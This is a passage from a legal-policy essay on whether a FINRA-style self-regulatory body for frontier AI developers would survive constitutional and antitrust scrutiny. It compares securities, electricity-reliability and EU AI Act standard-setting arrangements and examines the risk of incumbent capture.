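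The Fifth and Sixth Circuits disagreed about enforcement. The Authority investigated and punished trainers, and the Commission reviewed penalties only at the end. The Sixth Circuit thought the Commission could use its new power over the rules to control enforcement as closely as it wished. The Fifth Circuit held in 2024 that the Authority's private investigators and prosecutors were exercising government power with too little supervision. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told the appeals courts to reconsider, after upholding a telephone subsidy programme in which a private company did much of the administration but the Federal Communications Commission kept control.

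In *Alpine Securities*, the court made FINRA wait for SEC review before expelling a brokerage, because the firm might have collapsed before a later review could help it. The majority did not restrict FINRA's other powers, but Judge Justin Walker, dissenting in part, would have halted FINRA's entire case against the firm.

By the same reasoning, the small developer could argue that a private body's refusal should not take effect until the supervisor has reviewed it. A dangerous model might then stay on sale during the review. Congress could avoid this by giving emergency powers to the supervisor and leaving the private body to run the tests. Thomas proposed a similar division, in which the private body would handle examinations and lighter penalties while the supervisor concentrated on large fines and suspensions.

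The electricity industry offers a third model. After a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in 2003, Congress replaced voluntary reliability standards with binding ones. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, a private non-profit, drafts them for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. The Commission can approve a standard, send it back or order the corporation to write one on a particular subject, but it cannot rewrite the text. Under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning in the first horse-racing case, that could be too little control over the rules.

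The Commission has stronger powers over enforcement. It can penalise electricity companies directly, and the private body's penalties cannot take effect until the 31st day after it notifies the Commission. An AI statute could combine this delay with the SEC's power to change the rules of the bodies it supervises.

Such control would also help in an antitrust case. *Credit Suisse* required a regulator that had authority over the conduct and used it, so supervision strong enough to satisfy the Constitution would probably support implied preclusion too. But it would give the president more influence over the technical decisions, so a standard-setter could not easily have both antitrust protection and independence from the White House.

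### The case against insulation

The best-known warning is the case of the NASD, FINRA's predecessor. In 1994 two economists noticed that dealers on its Nasdaq market rarely quoted popular shares in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. The NASD had not stopped the practice. The Justice Department sued 24 dealers and settled in 1996, and investors later recovered about $1 billion in a private antitrust suit. The SEC then made the NASD give outsiders more seats on its board.

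Thomas cited the scandal as a mistake that an AI body could learn from. The scandal also weakens his claim that the statutory structure lets FINRA coordinate its members' standards of conduct without antitrust liability, since antitrust suits were a large part of the remedy. *Credit Suisse* might bar some similar suits today.

Other critics doubt that a FINRA for AI would have enough legal backing. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), Graham Steele accepted a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies but opposed using them to replace public oversight. Ramzanali and Lenhart observed that FINRA enforces securities statutes that Congress developed over almost a century, whereas an AI body would start with little more than its members' own standards. They also quoted the campaign group Better Markets, which found "little evidence"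 that FINRA polices brokers adequately, even with the SEC's backing.

An AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, compared with more than 3,000 at FINRA. Thomas thought the small number would make each member easier to watch, but he admitted that each would have outsized political influence. A dozen members could also reach a private agreement far more easily than FINRA's members could. The small developer might hold one seat among rivals that all train their models to refuse requests without outside help.

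The entry threshold may matter as much as the test. Thomas's proposal would initially cover any model trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a level that only a handful of models had reached when he wrote in July. Large developers might prefer a lower threshold that also covered their smaller rivals, or a definition that left out their own products. Thomas would therefore have the supervisor set the threshold and the body only advise on it.

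He was less worried that large companies would use the rules to keep out new ones, because frontier models already cost billions of dollars to build and testing would add little. He may be right about the price of a test, but that does not help the small developer, which could afford the test but failed it because of a decision about filters. Andrew Ferguson, who warned that regulation with an antitrust exemption would protect incumbents from new competitors, is now a vice chair of the group that Clayton leads, so the objection already has an advocate inside the administration.

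Defenders of insulation reply that large companies can capture any regulator, and that they already lobby the government in private. Open procedures would at least expose that influence. In the example, the body would publish the draft test, the small developer would object that its filter worked, and the supervisor would have to answer in writing before approving the rule. An appeal panel without industry members could order a second test of the complete product, or approve the model on condition that the developer protected it against theft. Either remedy would be much faster than a lawsuit.

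Thomas would also require separate majorities of the industry members and the independent members to accept each new independent member. This would keep out people one side distrusted, but it would let the industry members block a strong critic. The Lyme disease review had a similar problem with its conflict-of-interest rule.

Congress could keep the exemption narrow by protecting only the writing and use of tests that the supervisor has approved, leaving antitrust law in force for boycotts, prices and agreements about release dates. It could also keep treble damages against a company that deceives the body, which would have covered the scheme in *Hydrolevel*. Another useful provision comes from the electricity statute, under which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission must give weight to the private body's technical expertise but must not defer to it on how a standard affects competition.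 An AI supervisor with the same duty would need economists as well as engineers, because it would have to ask how leaving out filters affects small developers.

### The European Union

EU competition law would treat the AI Office differently from the private bodies that draft standards. The Office is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Because it exercises public powers, the competition rules would not apply to its decisions. The Act does not require approval before release, but the Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The company can ask the EU's General Court to annul the order, though the court would normally overturn a complex technical assessment only for a manifest error. The company could win compensation only for a sufficiently serious breach of EU law.

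Technical standards under the Act come from CEN and CENELEC, private European bodies in which industry experts do much of the drafting. Their standards can fall under Article 101. In *EMC Development v Commission* (2010), a small Swedish company that made a new type of cement claimed that larger producers had shaped the European cement standard to keep it out. The Commission rejected the complaint, and the General Court upheld that decision because the procedure had been open and transparent and the standard was not binding. The small developer would face the same difficulty, since a company can comply with the AI Act without following the standards. It would have a better case if it had been shut out of the drafting, or if customers in practice refused every model that did not meet the standard.
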